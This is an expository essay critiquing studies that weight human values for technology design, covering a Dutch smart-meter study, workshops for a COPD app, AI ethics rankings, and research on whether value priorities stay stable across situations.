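Ten experts compared the values using the Best Worst Method (BWM). Three were PhD candidates, three were managers at grid operators, and the others were advisers, developers or suppliers of energy services. The researchers asked them to put themselves in the place of the general public and answer as the public would. These are their average weights:

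| Value | Sociopolitical | Market | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.176 | – | 0.157 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.150 | – | 0.080 |
| Procedural justice (honest, open decision-making) | 0.146 | 0.112 | – |
| Reliability | 0.121 | 0.134 | – |
| Cost-effectiveness | 0.113 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Trust | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| Compatibility with other equipment | 0.093 | 0.124 | – |
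| Autonomy | 0.091 | – | 0.104 |
| Efficiency | – | 0.129 | – |
| Flexibility | – | 0.083 | – |
| Ownership | – | 0.083 | – |
| Disclosure of benefits and harms | – | 0.079 | – |
| Security and safety | – | – | 0.147 |
| Usability | – | – | 0.135 |
| Comfort | – | – | 0.127 |
| Distributive justice (fair sharing of costs and benefits) | – | – | 0.048 |
| *Equal weights, for comparison* | *0.125* | *0.111* | *0.111* |

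Privacy ranks first for sociopolitical and household acceptance, and cost-effectiveness ranks first for market acceptance. But the weights are fairly close to equal. Privacy's weight of 0.176 is only 1.4 times an equal share, and the top value weighs 1.9 times as much as the bottom one on the first list, 2.0 times on the second and 3.3 times on the third. A single expert could have rated her top value nine times as important as her bottom one.

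The weights could still change the result of a close choice. Suppose a new design scores 0.10 higher for privacy and 0.15 lower for autonomy than the old one, and is otherwise the same. The old design scores higher overall with equal weights, but the new one scores higher with the sociopolitical weights.

Averaging may have hidden stronger views. If one expert gives privacy a weight of 0.30 and reliability 0.05, and another does the reverse, both values average 0.175, although each expert considers one value six times as important as the other. Van de Kaa and colleagues published only the averages, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed that the values were about equally important or disagreed about which ones mattered.

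The order at the top is also fragile. Privacy leads security and safety by 0.010 on the household list. If one of the ten experts had moved 0.05 of her weight from privacy to security and safety, the two values would have tied.

These two values also overlap. Security and safety includes protection from cyber-attacks and from the loss of users' data, so an expert could give weight to people's worries about their energy readings under both values. Together the two values have a weight of 0.304, which may be an example of splitting bias.

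The misfit between answers and weights, ξ, averaged 0.056, which is respectable but less impressive than the researchers suggest. They describe the answers as highly consistent because this average is closer to zero than to one, but in the linear model they used, ξ never gets close to one. With eight values, even an expert who contradicted herself badly by answering 9 to every question would have a ξ of only about 0.21.

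### The same value in second and eighth place

Environmental sustainability ranked second of eight values for sociopolitical acceptance and eighth of nine for household acceptance. It also fell from second to last among the five values that appear on both lists, so the values found only on the household list, such as comfort and usability, don't fully explain the drop. Privacy weighed 1.2 times as much as environmental sustainability on the sociopolitical list and twice as much on the household list.

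The same ten people gave both answers, so the question must have made the difference. They were estimating how much each value affects a particular kind of acceptance. They may well have thought that a green meter wins political support while households care more about who sees their data. Neither weight says how much protecting the environment matters, and a designer who wanted one set of weights for the meter would first have to decide whose acceptance she was after. (Acceptance is in any case not proof that a design is right.)

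Van de Kaa and colleagues call their result the "first hard evidence" that guaranteeing privacy is important for acceptance. That claim is too strong. Privacy concerns had already delayed the Dutch rollout, and people who worked on smart meters presumably knew that, so they may just have repeated the accepted explanation of what went wrong. Researchers could get harder evidence by offering households meters that differ in how well they protect privacy and counting how many households refuse each one.

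The researchers made no such comparison, and nobody designed a meter with the weights. They did connect the weight of cost-effectiveness to a real policy. Switching to a smart meter cost about 80 euros, and the Netherlands decided to install the meters for free between 2015 and 2020. The researchers expected this to help adoption but did not measure whether it did.

Elsewhere they are more cautious, calling the study a proof of concept that is not meant as policy advice. They acknowledge assuming, without testing it, that the ranking of values determines acceptance. They also assumed that people are willing to trade every value off against the others, though some values may work as constraints. They doubt whether a single expert can represent a group as varied as households. Some of their experts suggested dividing households into smaller groups, such as people who watch prices and people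 with technical skills.

### Can experts answer for the public?

Van de Kaa and colleagues rightly say that it would be impossible to assess every individual's opinion, but a sample would be enough. The household list needs only 15 comparisons per person, few enough for an ordinary survey. Researchers could also have asked the experts to predict the survey results and then checked their predictions.

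The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of a survey on responsible AI, warns that AI developers are often a relatively homogeneous group and may build their own assumptions into AI without noticing, which is a reason to expect errors.

*Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, however, reports close agreement between members of the public and health professionals in Wales who ranked ethical principles for AI in healthcare. Beneficence, or doing good, came first overall, and both groups put solidarity second to last and environmental impact last. The professionals gave their own views, so the survey does not show how well they would have guessed the public's.

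The bigger differences were between people with different attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of it ranked autonomy first and beneficence sixth, while autonomy came third overall. This held among both the public and the professionals. An expert who correctly guessed the average ranking would therefore still be wrong about the sceptics. They may be the most important people to ask in a study of acceptance, because they are presumably the most likely to refuse the technology.

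Khan and Prithula (2025), in *Weight Derivation in the Absence of Empirical Ground Truth*, replace the human experts with ones simulated by language models. Their method adapts the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, and then revise their own. Simulation makes the procedure easy to repeat, but if one model simulates the whole panel, agreement among its members is weak evidence of anything beyond that model's tendencies.

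### The workshops for Aerial

Ziegfeld and colleagues instead wanted to use Aerial, the app for COPD patients, to develop a workshop method, and they present what the participants decided as an illustration. They started with a focus group of a GP, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and turned the dilemmas the group described into three short stories about the app.

Three people from the researchers' own institute then spent two hours discussing how the app should behave in each story and why. One remarked that a patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". They debated whether the app may recommend more doctor's visits for a smoker with severe symptoms than for a non-smoker who looks after himself. One participant thought smoking was private and that people would hide it if they felt judged. Another objected that an app that ignores smoking treats the symptoms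 but not the cause.

The participants struggled to name values. They mostly gave examples from their own lives, which the facilitator translated into value terms and checked with them where possible. The researchers categorised the remaining comments afterwards. The resulting list of ten values therefore depends partly on how the researchers understood these examples.

For the second workshop, the researchers kept only autonomy, well-being and the pressure on healthcare. They used existing literature to break each one down into "contributors", measurable factors that raise or lower it. Pain and stress lower well-being, for example, and social support contributes to both well-being and autonomy. The three participants were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD himself or herself. In two and a half hours, they went through these steps:

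1. Each participant chose the most relevant contributors from a set of cards and narrowed them down to three. The group then agreed on a joint top three.
2. They placed these three along an arrow on a gameboard, with the most important at the top. The gaps between the cards showed how much more important one was than another.
3. Each contributor had a scale with five levels. The participants put coloured chips on each level to show which advice would be acceptable there: green for home care without medication, yellow for taking medication at home, and red for contacting a healthcare professional the same day. A level could have chips of more than one colour.
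4. They reconsidered the chips for combinations of contributors, and then for exceptional situations such as a pandemic.

The chips define what the researchers call acceptable ranges. These ranges are closer to what Aerial needs than a weight is, because they directly specify the symptom levels at which the app may still advise a patient to stay at home.

The participants also added shortness of breath, which was missing from the researchers' list. They said it is usually more relevant in COPD than pain, so they wrote it on a blank card and put it in their top three.

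Therapy adherence, meaning how closely a patient follows her treatment, was another of the three. (The published account is inconsistent about the third.) The researchers had classed adherence under autonomy, which is debatable. A patient who stops taking a drug because she dislikes its effects is making her own decision, but she would score badly for adherence.

### The most cautious advice wins

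When contributors led to different advice, the participants decided that the app should give the most cautious option. For example, if a patient's breathing was fine but her adherence warranted a doctor's visit, the app should send her to the doctor. The participants said they wanted to prevent illness and be on the safe side.

This rule makes the weights unnecessary. The participants had spaced the contributors along the arrow, but under the rule the least important one can override the other two. Adding a contributor can also make the app more cautious, but never less. Suppose each contributor triggers a referral to a doctor on 10% of days, independently of the others. The app would then refer the patient on 27% of days with three contributors and 65% with ten. The increase would be smaller in practice because real symptoms tend to worsen together.

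Participants in an earlier pilot gave a more flexible answer. They thought that moderate pain should normally lead to medication at home, but that a patient who hardly ever takes her medication should see a doctor, who could find out what is stopping her. A weighted sum cannot express this because it leaves out interactions between factors.

The participants in the main workshop also agreed that the app should ignore staff shortages, since these should not limit the care a patient gets. Together with the rule about caution, this decision leaves pressure on healthcare, one of the three values they had come to specify, with little influence on the advice. They knew that shortages are uncommon in COPD care, and one of them pointed out that medicines run short more often in cancer care. Their view might change if COPD patients had to compete for appointments, and it might have been different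 if the workshop had included someone who was waiting for one.

Ziegfeld and colleagues recruited the participants through their own networks and say that future workshops need people who better represent the stakeholders. They did not change Aerial's thresholds or test new ones on patients. They also leave open how to turn workshop results into a mathematical model. The rule about caution would be easy to program because it needs only the positions of the chips. Someone could then run the old and new thresholds on past patients' records and count how many flare-ups each would have caught early and how many unnecessary visits it would have caused.

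### Weighing principles for AI in general

Other researchers have ranked broad principles that might apply to many AI systems. People tend to approve of all of these principles, so their ratings give a designer little help when two principles conflict. Menicucci and Cipriani (2026), in *Potential for Harm and Privacy Are Top AI Ethics Concerns*, asked a representative sample of 300 UK adults to rate fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and non-maleficence (not causing harm). Non-maleficence and privacy got the highest ratings, but respondents strongly endorsed all five.

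Counting how often people mention a principle is also a poor substitute for ranking. *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine* describes workshops in which teams listed the ethical issues raised by medical AI and then ranked their top ten. Fairness came up 12 times and model validity 11 times, but most teams ranked validity near the top, while fairness often came fifth or lower. The teams also disagreed about privacy and transparency, each of which came first for one team and lower for the others.

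Lee (2026), in *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, complains that earlier research has reached no consensus on priorities, and tries to establish universal ones by comparing how 17 principles ranked across 37 studies. The smart-meter results suggest why there is no consensus. If the same ten experts can rank a value second for one purpose and next to last for another, there is no reason to expect studies of different systems to agree. A universal ranking would average out differences that a designer needs to know about.

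In the largest of the recent studies, *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,789 US adults and kept the answers of 1,649. Participants chose between two ways an AI system could behave in each of ten scenarios, one for each pair of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little in savings wants help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The system can first take him through the consequences (helpfulness) or write the letter as he asks (autonomy).

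Each scenario appeared twice with the options in reverse order, and a choice counted only if the person made it both times. People did so for about 79% of the pairs. A person's weight for a value is the share of her counted choices in which she chose that value.

Safety had the highest weight for 32.6% of the participants, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. Yet the average weights were about 0.20 for four of the values and 0.16 for equity. Averages can therefore be almost equal even when every value is somebody's first choice, and this may also be true of the smart-meter averages.

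As with best–worst scaling, one person's weights show only the order of her preferences. If all her choices count and she ranks the five values in a strict order, her weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Her preference between two values also depends on a single story. Someone who thinks the user should get his letter at once might still want the system to slow the user down if he were about to stop taking his medicine.

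Mitic and colleagues then calculated which AI models would suit these people best. They scored a match by multiplying the person's weight for each value by the model's weight for it and adding the results. By this measure, people would find a closer match by choosing between two imaginary models, one with all its weight on honesty and the other with all its weight on autonomy, than by choosing among 23 existing language models. The average shortfall from a perfect match would be 0.074 instead of 0.140.

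The measure favours extreme models, though. A person might give safety a weight of 0.30, honesty 0.25, autonomy 0.20, helpfulness 0.15 and equity 0.10. A model with the same weights scores 0.225, but a model that puts all its weight on safety scores 0.30. Few people would want an assistant that is never helpful or honest unless safety requires it. Mitic and colleagues acknowledge that the two-model result depends on how they score a match. They did not build either model, so nobody has tested how people would like using one.

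### From weights to a choice of system

In *Decoding Beyond the Algorithm*, a master's thesis that Rezaei supervised, Koster (2024) used BWM itself to compare three options for detecting financial fraud with AI. The criteria fell into six groups: policy, technical, organisational, social, financial and legal. People from the accounting and consulting firm PwC stood in for the stakeholders, including AI developers and regulatory experts, and their priorities varied. Koster combined their answers with a Bayesian version of BWM, which keeps track of the uncertainty.

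The weighted scores favoured developing a system in-house over buying one. Unlike in the smart-meter study, the weights led to a choice between options. But the decision was semi-hypothetical, so the study cannot show whether following the weights would have given a company a better system.

Some studies illustrate such a calculation without asking anyone for weights. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) compares two imaginary systems for medical diagnosis. System A has learned from large amounts of patient data and is more accurate. System B uses less data, protects privacy better and works more evenly across different groups of patients. The scores run from 1 to 4:

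| | Accuracy | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| System B | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If accuracy has weight w and the other two values share the rest, the weighted sum is 2 + 2w for System A and 4 − w for System B. System A therefore scores higher only if w is more than two thirds. System B scores higher in four of the example's five clinical settings. The exception is the emergency department, where the totals are 3.4 for A and 3.3 for B.

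The paper states that its weights and scores are invented, so the example isn't evidence of what patients or doctors want. It is useful for its threshold of two thirds. A hospital that knew this threshold would not need exact weights from its staff. It would only need to ask them whether accuracy matters more than twice as much as privacy and fairness together, given the ranges of the scores.

The example also sets no privacy limit for the two systems, although the paper's theory counts privacy among the values that should set limits before any weighing begins. If the hospital required a privacy score of at least 3, it would have to reject System A, even in the emergency department.

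## Do people's value priorities stay the same from one situation to another?

If Aerial's designers give each patient one set of weights, they assume that a patient who ranks autonomy second in an interview will still rank it second when she can hardly breathe. People make a similar assumption about each other. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) observes that knowing a person's values makes others feel they also know what that person will do.

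According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract goals that transcend situations. For Schwartz, this means that the same value can apply in many settings. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. This definition leaves open whether honesty is equally important to a person in each setting.

The theory also covers how values lead to action. In Schwartz's example, going to church might serve the values of tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Each value's influence on the decision depends on its relevance to the act and its importance to the person. Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, adds that values may have little effect on behaviour unless they conflict, because otherwise habit is enough to guide it.

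A person's behaviour can therefore change while her ranking stays the same. Suppose a patient always puts well-being first and autonomy second. When her symptoms are mild, staying at home is as good for her lungs as seeing a doctor, so she chooses based on autonomy and stays at home. When they are bad, a doctor can help her lungs, so she goes. She applied the same ranking both times, though someone who saw only her choices might think autonomy had become less important to her.

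Schwartz wrote in 1992 that researchers would understand concrete decisions better if they combined general ratings with measures for particular contexts (quoted in Heath, 2004, *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*).

### Stability over time

When Rokeach had people rank the values on his list in several waves of a survey, their earlier and later rankings correlated at about 0.75. Correlations were similar for students who repeated the Portrait Values Questionnaire. According to a 2022 review by Lilach Sagiv and Schwartz, the order of adults' values is largely stable, though life events can shift it. When women become mothers, they often start to value stability more and openness to change less, while men who become fathers typically don't.

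Public events can also affect people's value priorities. American surveys from 1994, 2003 and 2005 suggest that the attacks of 11 September 2001 temporarily changed the order of people's values. The attacks may have made certain values come to mind more easily without changing how much people cared about them in the long run.

Stability over time is weak evidence of stability across situations, because people who answer a value questionnaire twice usually do so in similar situations, with no decision to make either time. The type of question also affects how stable their priorities seem. In an American survey experiment from 2010, small changes in the information people received altered their value choices, and the effect was clearer when they rated values than when they ranked them.

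### How well general priorities predict behaviour

If people's priorities were completely different in each situation, a general questionnaire could not predict what they do. Schwartz and two colleagues tested whether it could with 90 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The students filled in a value survey, then divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. They could take 2.5 shekels and give the partner 2, take 2.5 and give nothing, or take 3 and give 1. The first option counted as cooperation because it gave the partner the most and cost the student half a shekel compared with the third.

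The importance students gave to benevolence correlated with cooperation at 0.38, and the importance they gave to power at −0.37. Students who valued universalism (0.32) or conformity (0.12) more also tended to cooperate more, while those who valued achievement or hedonism more tended to keep more (both just under −0.2). The other four values had correlations close to zero. Schwartz had predicted this because he considered them less relevant to the choice.

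Together, the six relevant values accounted for 28% of the variation in whether students cooperated. With only 90 people, some of this fit would arise by chance, and the usual correction lowers the figure to about 23%, which is still respectable for a single choice. But the students had just spent time thinking about their values, which may have made them more likely to act on them. Schwartz also chose a game because it kept the situation the same for everyone, so the experiment compares different people in one situation and cannot show whether a person's priorities stay the same across situations.

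Outside the laboratory, some values are more closely related to behaviour than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the everyday behaviour that expresses them. The relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

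Social norms may explain the weak results. Most people help their friends whether or not benevolence is especially important to them, so their behaviour reveals little about their values. This would also explain why benevolence predicted behaviour in the game, where players were anonymous to their partners and norms would have had less influence. Self-direction, the value closest to autonomy, predicted behaviour moderately well, which is encouraging for Aerial, but a patient's security score would be a poor guide to her behaviour.

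An average correlation can also hide differences between people who care about a value and people who don't. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, therefore estimated quantile correlations, which can differ between the upper and lower ends of a distribution. The more important people considered a value, the more strongly it was related to the matching behaviour. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found that highly important values still correlated more strongly than less important ones with what people did one and two years later, in a sample of between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults.

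The evidence is mixed. When 1,857 people in four countries rated their own behaviour and a partner's, the strength of the relation between a value and behaviour did not depend on how important the value was. If Lee and colleagues are right that it does, designers can trust the top of a patient's ranking more than the bottom, since someone who cares little about autonomy may still refuse a doctor's appointment for another reason, such as rain.

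### Four ways a situation can matter

When a patient decides differently in two situations, her priorities may have changed, or something else may have. The table gives an example of each possibility and shows which instruments can represent it. "Conditional rules" are instructions designers write for particular circumstances, such as "if the patient is in hospital, use these weights".

| What changes | Example | General questionnaire | Best Worst Method (BWM) for this context | Conditional rules |
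|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which values are at stake | Aerial offers to send a patient's readings to her insurer, so privacy now matters too | Shows how important a listed value is, but not when it matters | Yes, if privacy is one of the criteria | Yes |
| What the value means | At home, autonomy means managing her own medication; in hospital, it means being able to refuse a treatment | No, because one score covers both meanings | Yes, if the criterion has a definition that fits the context | Yes, with a definition for each context |
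| The amounts at stake | A visit to the doctor would spare her one breathless day this week but five next week | No | Only if the questions state amounts | Yes, for example with a threshold |
| The priority itself | She normally accepts one visit to avoid one breathless day, but would accept three in the months after a frightening flare-up | Only if she fills it in again | Yes, if she repeats it | Yes, if designers know when to change the weights |

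Conditional rules can represent all four changes, but someone has to decide what goes into them. A rule that doubles the weight of well-being after a flare-up is only as good as the evidence for doubling it. BWM can supply the weights for each context but can't identify which context a patient is in, so designers who want to use context would need both BWM and conditional rules.

In the example about amounts, the designers can keep the same weights if they score well-being on a fixed scale based on days of breathlessness, because a visit that prevents more of those days then gets more points.

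A change in the priority itself is the hardest to prove. After the flare-up, the patient might say that breathless days now frighten her, so each one involves more suffering than before, even though her priorities are the same. Researchers can redescribe nearly any reversal this way, and if they may do so after seeing the answers, no result could count against stable priorities. A fair test would fix the values, their definitions and the amounts in advance, then vary something else, such as whether the patient is deciding at home or in a waiting room.

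### Rankings for particular issues

The psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz (1996) challenged the idea of a single ranking most directly, arguing that people construct a new order of values for each issue. Heath recounts their example of somebody who opposes capital punishment but supports abortion. This person ranks the sanctity of life above the state's freedom to take a life when considering capital punishment, but below a woman's free choice when considering abortion.

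This doesn't have to be a change of priorities, though Seligman and Katz regard it as one. Someone who always ranks a woman's free choice first, the sanctity of life second and the state's freedom third would hold both opinions. The order reverses only if the woman's choice and the state's freedom count as one value, "freedom", which then has two quite different meanings.

Heath explains that most researchers in this field measure people's values twice and do something in between. Seligman and Katz, for example, had people write an essay about the issue in question. If the second ranking differs from the first, the issue may have changed the person's priorities, or writing the essay may just have made some values easier to think of.

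Asking people about their values in a particular area produces different results from asking about their values in life generally. Seligman, Syme and Gilchrist (1994), in *The Role of Values and Ethical Principles in Judgments of Environmental Dilemmas*, had people assess values as guiding principles both in their lives and for the environment. The two sets of answers related differently to how people judged environmental dilemmas. A designer who wants to predict judgements about the environment therefore cannot assume that answers to the general question will predict them as well as answers to the specific one.

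Another way to study context is to ask people which values they consider relevant to an issue. In *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*, students ranked Rokeach's 18 goals as guiding principles in their lives, then ranked them by relevance to abortion and to nuclear weapons. Opponents and supporters of abortion both considered equality, self-respect and inner harmony relevant to the issue. So people can agree about which values are relevant and still take opposite positions, perhaps because they disagree about whose equality is in question.

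The word "rhetorical" in the title suggests that people may take a position first and then choose values that justify it. If so, issue-specific rankings would predict opinions well because the opinions had shaped the rankings, and an app could not use them to predict what a person would want in a case she had not considered.

There is also a case for using fewer context-specific values. In *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and Public Opinion*, Goren, Schoen and colleagues disagree with research that uses one set of values to explain Americans' opinions on economic welfare, another for culture and a third for foreign policy. They argue that two broad groups of values from Schwartz's theory, self-transcendence and conservation, guide opinions in all the major policy areas. General values could therefore be useful in many areas even if specific ones add something in each.

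### An experiment with environmental conflicts

Heath varied the situation more systematically in two surveys in Victoria, Canada, with 225 and 284 residents. Participants filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, which provided general ratings of protecting the environment and pursuing economic gain. They then read about a realistic conflict between these two values and rated each value's importance again for different versions of the story. The versions varied in how soon the environmental damage would occur, whether the participant's own interests were involved, and what the social norm was. The second survey also varied how soon the economic gain would arrive.

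People's ratings changed with the situation. The timing of the damage had the largest effect, followed by self-interest. The social norm had an effect only when people had to decide in public rather than in private. This suggests that the answers reflect more than what people care about, because an audience doesn't change how much a forest matters. The audience may have changed what people were willing to say, or brought in another value, such as getting on with the neighbours.

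General ratings still mattered, because the more strongly someone endorsed a value in the questionnaire, the less the situation affected their rating of it. The situation had the most effect on people who endorsed neither value strongly, while people who clearly ranked one value above the other tended to change less. Heath concludes that situational ratings vary within a framework provided by general ratings, though not unpredictably.

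Howes and Gifford (2009), in *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, also found that ratings varied with the situation among 276 residents who received a questionnaire by post. This may not be independent confirmation, because Robert Gifford supervised Heath's dissertation and the two designs are very similar.

The effect of timing is the hardest to interpret. Damage that will occur soon may seem more certain or harder to prevent, so people may have believed that more was at stake. They could then rate the environment higher without changing how much economic gain they would require to accept a given amount of damage. Heath could have tested this by telling people how certain the damage was and asking how much economic gain would compensate for a stated amount of it in each version. If their answers stayed the same across versions, their priorities would have been stable and only their estimate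 of the stakes would have changed.

Designers face the same practical problem either way. If Aerial asked patients during a flare-up how important well-being was, they would probably give higher numbers than on a quiet day. If the designers then multiplied those numbers by well-being scores that already reflected the flare-up, they would count its severity twice.

### What people picture when they think of a value

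A value instantiation is a concrete act or situation that a person associates with a value. One person may associate equality with equal pay, and another with everyone having to queue. Even if they rate equality the same, they may disagree about what an employer should do.

Researchers compared value instantiations in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom and found some meaningful differences between the countries, but larger ones between people within each country. People tended to associate creativity with art and not with science, more strongly in the UK than in Brazil, though whether this tendency appeared may have depended on how the researchers presented art and science. Someone who rates creativity as very important might therefore never think of it when deciding whether to study chemistry.

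Schwartz's maps of questionnaire items don't show whether people picture the same acts when they think of creativity. People in many countries treat creativity as similar to freedom and curiosity, but they could still be picturing different acts. The SVS explains creativity as "uniqueness, imagination", which fits a painting as well as an experiment, so respondents could have either in mind.

Since the larger differences were between individuals, a separate version of Aerial for each country would not solve the problem. A simpler remedy is to ask each patient for an example before she compares the values. If one patient says that autonomy means cooking her own meals and another says it means refusing to go to hospital, the same weight on autonomy should not lead to the same advice for both. The designers would have to allow for this when they score the options, because the weight is a single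 number and does not record what each patient means by autonomy.

### The same teenager at home and at school

Researchers can also ask people to rate the same values several times, each time for a different part of their lives. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) had adolescents from majority and minority groups in Israel and Germany rate values for their family, their school and their country of residence. The researchers then correlated the ratings across contexts, which shows whether people who rate a value highly in one context also do so in another.

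Even when such a correlation is perfect, a person's ranking of values can change between situations. Suppose three patients rate privacy 6, 5 and 4 at home, and 4, 3 and 2 in hospital. The correlation is 1, because the patients stay in the same order. But if the first patient rates well-being 5 in both places, she ranks privacy above well-being at home and below it in hospital. A designer who relied on the correlation would wrongly conclude that one ranking was enough for her in both places.

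A low correlation between contexts can also be misleading. Students' self-direction scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire had a correlation of at most 0.70 with their own earlier scores, even though the context was the same. If the correlation between home and school were 0.65, most of the apparent inconsistency could come from the ordinary unreliability of the answers. Researchers would need to ask about the same context twice to find out how much came from the change of context.

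In *Value differentiation in adolescence*, Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues (2012) studied value differentiation, which they define as the degree to which the importance of a person's values varies with context. Their 3,497 participants had average ages of about 11 and 16, and came from majority and immigrant groups in the same two countries. The researchers expected value differentiation to arise when different parts of a person's life promote conflicting values. For instance, a girl whose family prizes obedience and whose teachers prize independent thinking may value obedience more at home and independent thinking more at school.

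In *Value-differentiation and self-esteem among majority and immigrant youth*, Daniel, Boehnke and Knafo-Noam found that among 4,007 Israelis aged 11 to 18, those whose priorities differed more from place to place tended to have lower self-esteem. This casts doubt on the idea that such differences are merely a sensible adaptation, but the correlation does not reveal the cause. Conflicting expectations might lower a teenager's self-esteem, or teenagers who are unsure of themselves might adapt more to the people around them. The correlation might also be partly an artefact, if unhappy teenagers fill in long questionnaires less carefully and their answers vary more as a result.

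Adolescents may not be typical in this respect, since they are still forming their values. COPD mainly affects older people, who have had decades to work out what matters to them. But becoming ill is a large change, and a patient who knew how she felt about independence at work may never have had to consider how she feels about depending on an oxygen bottle.

### Value lists for a single context

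All these researchers gave people a list of values and varied the context. Enrico Liscio and colleagues at Delft University of Technology argue that the list itself should depend on the context. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for building such a list from what people write about an issue.

The method has two phases, and people make all the judgements about values in both. In the first, several annotators work separately. Each reads comments from a large collection and notes the values that seem to lie behind them. Software picks out comments that differ from those the annotator has already seen, so that she doesn't keep reading the same complaint. In the second phase, the annotators compare their lists. The software flags entries with similar meanings, and the annotators decide together whether to merge them.

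For Aerial, the annotators might read what patients have written about being monitored at home. One patient might complain that the sensors make her feel like an invalid, and another that her husband checks the readings more often than she does. An annotator might label these concerns dignity and privacy, which are not among the three values the designers are weighing. The annotators might also have found shortness of breath mentioned before Aerial's workshop, where participants had to add it on a blank card.

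Liscio and colleagues tested the method on two subjects, COVID-19 measures and sustainable energy. Six annotators produced the lists of values, and two policy experts and 52 people recruited online evaluated them. The values were specific to their context, consistent between different groups of annotators and understandable to ordinary readers. A follow-up from 2022, *What Values Should an Agent Align With?*, increased the number of online evaluators to 72 and compared the lists with Schwartz's values. The evaluators found the listed values more specific to the context than Schwartz's and better suited to labelling people's comments.

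The first of these advantages is unsurprising, because the annotators derived the lists from comments on the same two subjects. The consistency is more impressive, since different annotators could easily have grouped the same opinions differently. But nobody tested whether policies or apps based on the new lists served people better than ones based on Schwartz's. A list can also include only values that appear in the comments, so patients too ill or busy to comment have no influence on it.

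Axies identifies values but does not rank them, so designers would still have to measure priorities afterwards, with BWM for example. They also could not compare priorities across contexts. If one list contains "dignity" and "privacy" and another contains "landscape" and "affordable energy", it makes no sense to ask whether someone's ranking has stayed the same. Designers could link each specific value to a general one, but the result would depend on which general value they chose. For example, a patient's wish not to feel like an invalid might count as self-direction or as "face".

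### The cost of asking again

Designers could measure priorities separately for every context, but the number of questions would soon become unmanageable. With five values, BWM requires seven comparisons. Suppose Aerial distinguishes contexts by whether a patient is stable or getting worse, alone or with someone, at home or away, and using the app by day or by night. These four distinctions produce 16 contexts, so each patient would have to make 112 comparisons. A fifth distinction would double that to 224.

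The designers could reduce the number of comparisons by measuring one set of weights and then asking the patient whether each of the four circumstances would change her answers. If she says that only being alone would, she repeats the seven comparisons for that case and makes 14 in total. This method would miss circumstances that matter only in combination. For example, she might worry about being alone at night but not about being alone or being up at night in general. The designers could include a few such combinations if patients mention them in interviews.

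The extra questions also add errors, because people's answers vary somewhat even when nothing has changed. Some differences between contexts will therefore be accidental. If the app treats every difference as a real change of priority, it will give a patient different advice at home and away for no reason she would recognise. Repeating the comparisons for one context would show how much her answers vary anyway, and the app could ignore differences smaller than that. Alternatively, designers could estimate priorities in each context from what patients choose there. This avoids the questionnaires but requires enough choices to make an estimate.

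Designers might also measure the average effect of context in a sample of patients, but Heath's results suggest that applying it to everyone would produce errors. People with strong general priorities responded less to the situation. If the weight of well-being rises by 0.1 on average when people are alone, adding 0.1 to every patient's weight and reducing the others to compensate would be too large an adjustment for patients with strong priorities and too small for those with no clear priority. The app could reserve its additional questions for the second group, whose general weights are the least reliable guide to what they will want.

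## Can priorities be estimated from what people choose and the reasons they give?

Suppose Aerial's records show that a patient stayed home on all ten days when the app advised her to see a doctor. These were real decisions about her own lungs, and general value questionnaires do not ask about such decisions. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) cites critics who find these questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context.

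But the ten decisions need not mean that she ranks autonomy above well-being. She may put well-being first but wrongly believe that the doctor can't help her, or she may intend to go each time but put it off. In either case, an app that follows her priorities should keep advising her to go.

### Why watching longer does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that collecting more choices does not solve this problem without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a number for how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Nobody can observe either one directly.

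For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. The result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Here are four explanations of the patient's behaviour:

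| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she did | She always picks what she wants most |
| Nothing in particular | She behaves this way whatever she wants |
| The opposite of what she did | She always picks what she wants least |
| Well-being first, then autonomy | She underestimates danger when she is used to being breathless, and she puts off phone calls |

The first three explanations are absurd as accounts of a person, but each needs a program hardly longer than a description of the behaviour. The fourth is the sort of explanation a friend might give, but it needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also can't rule out the reverse of the fourth, in which the patient wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, because the two programs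 are about equally long.

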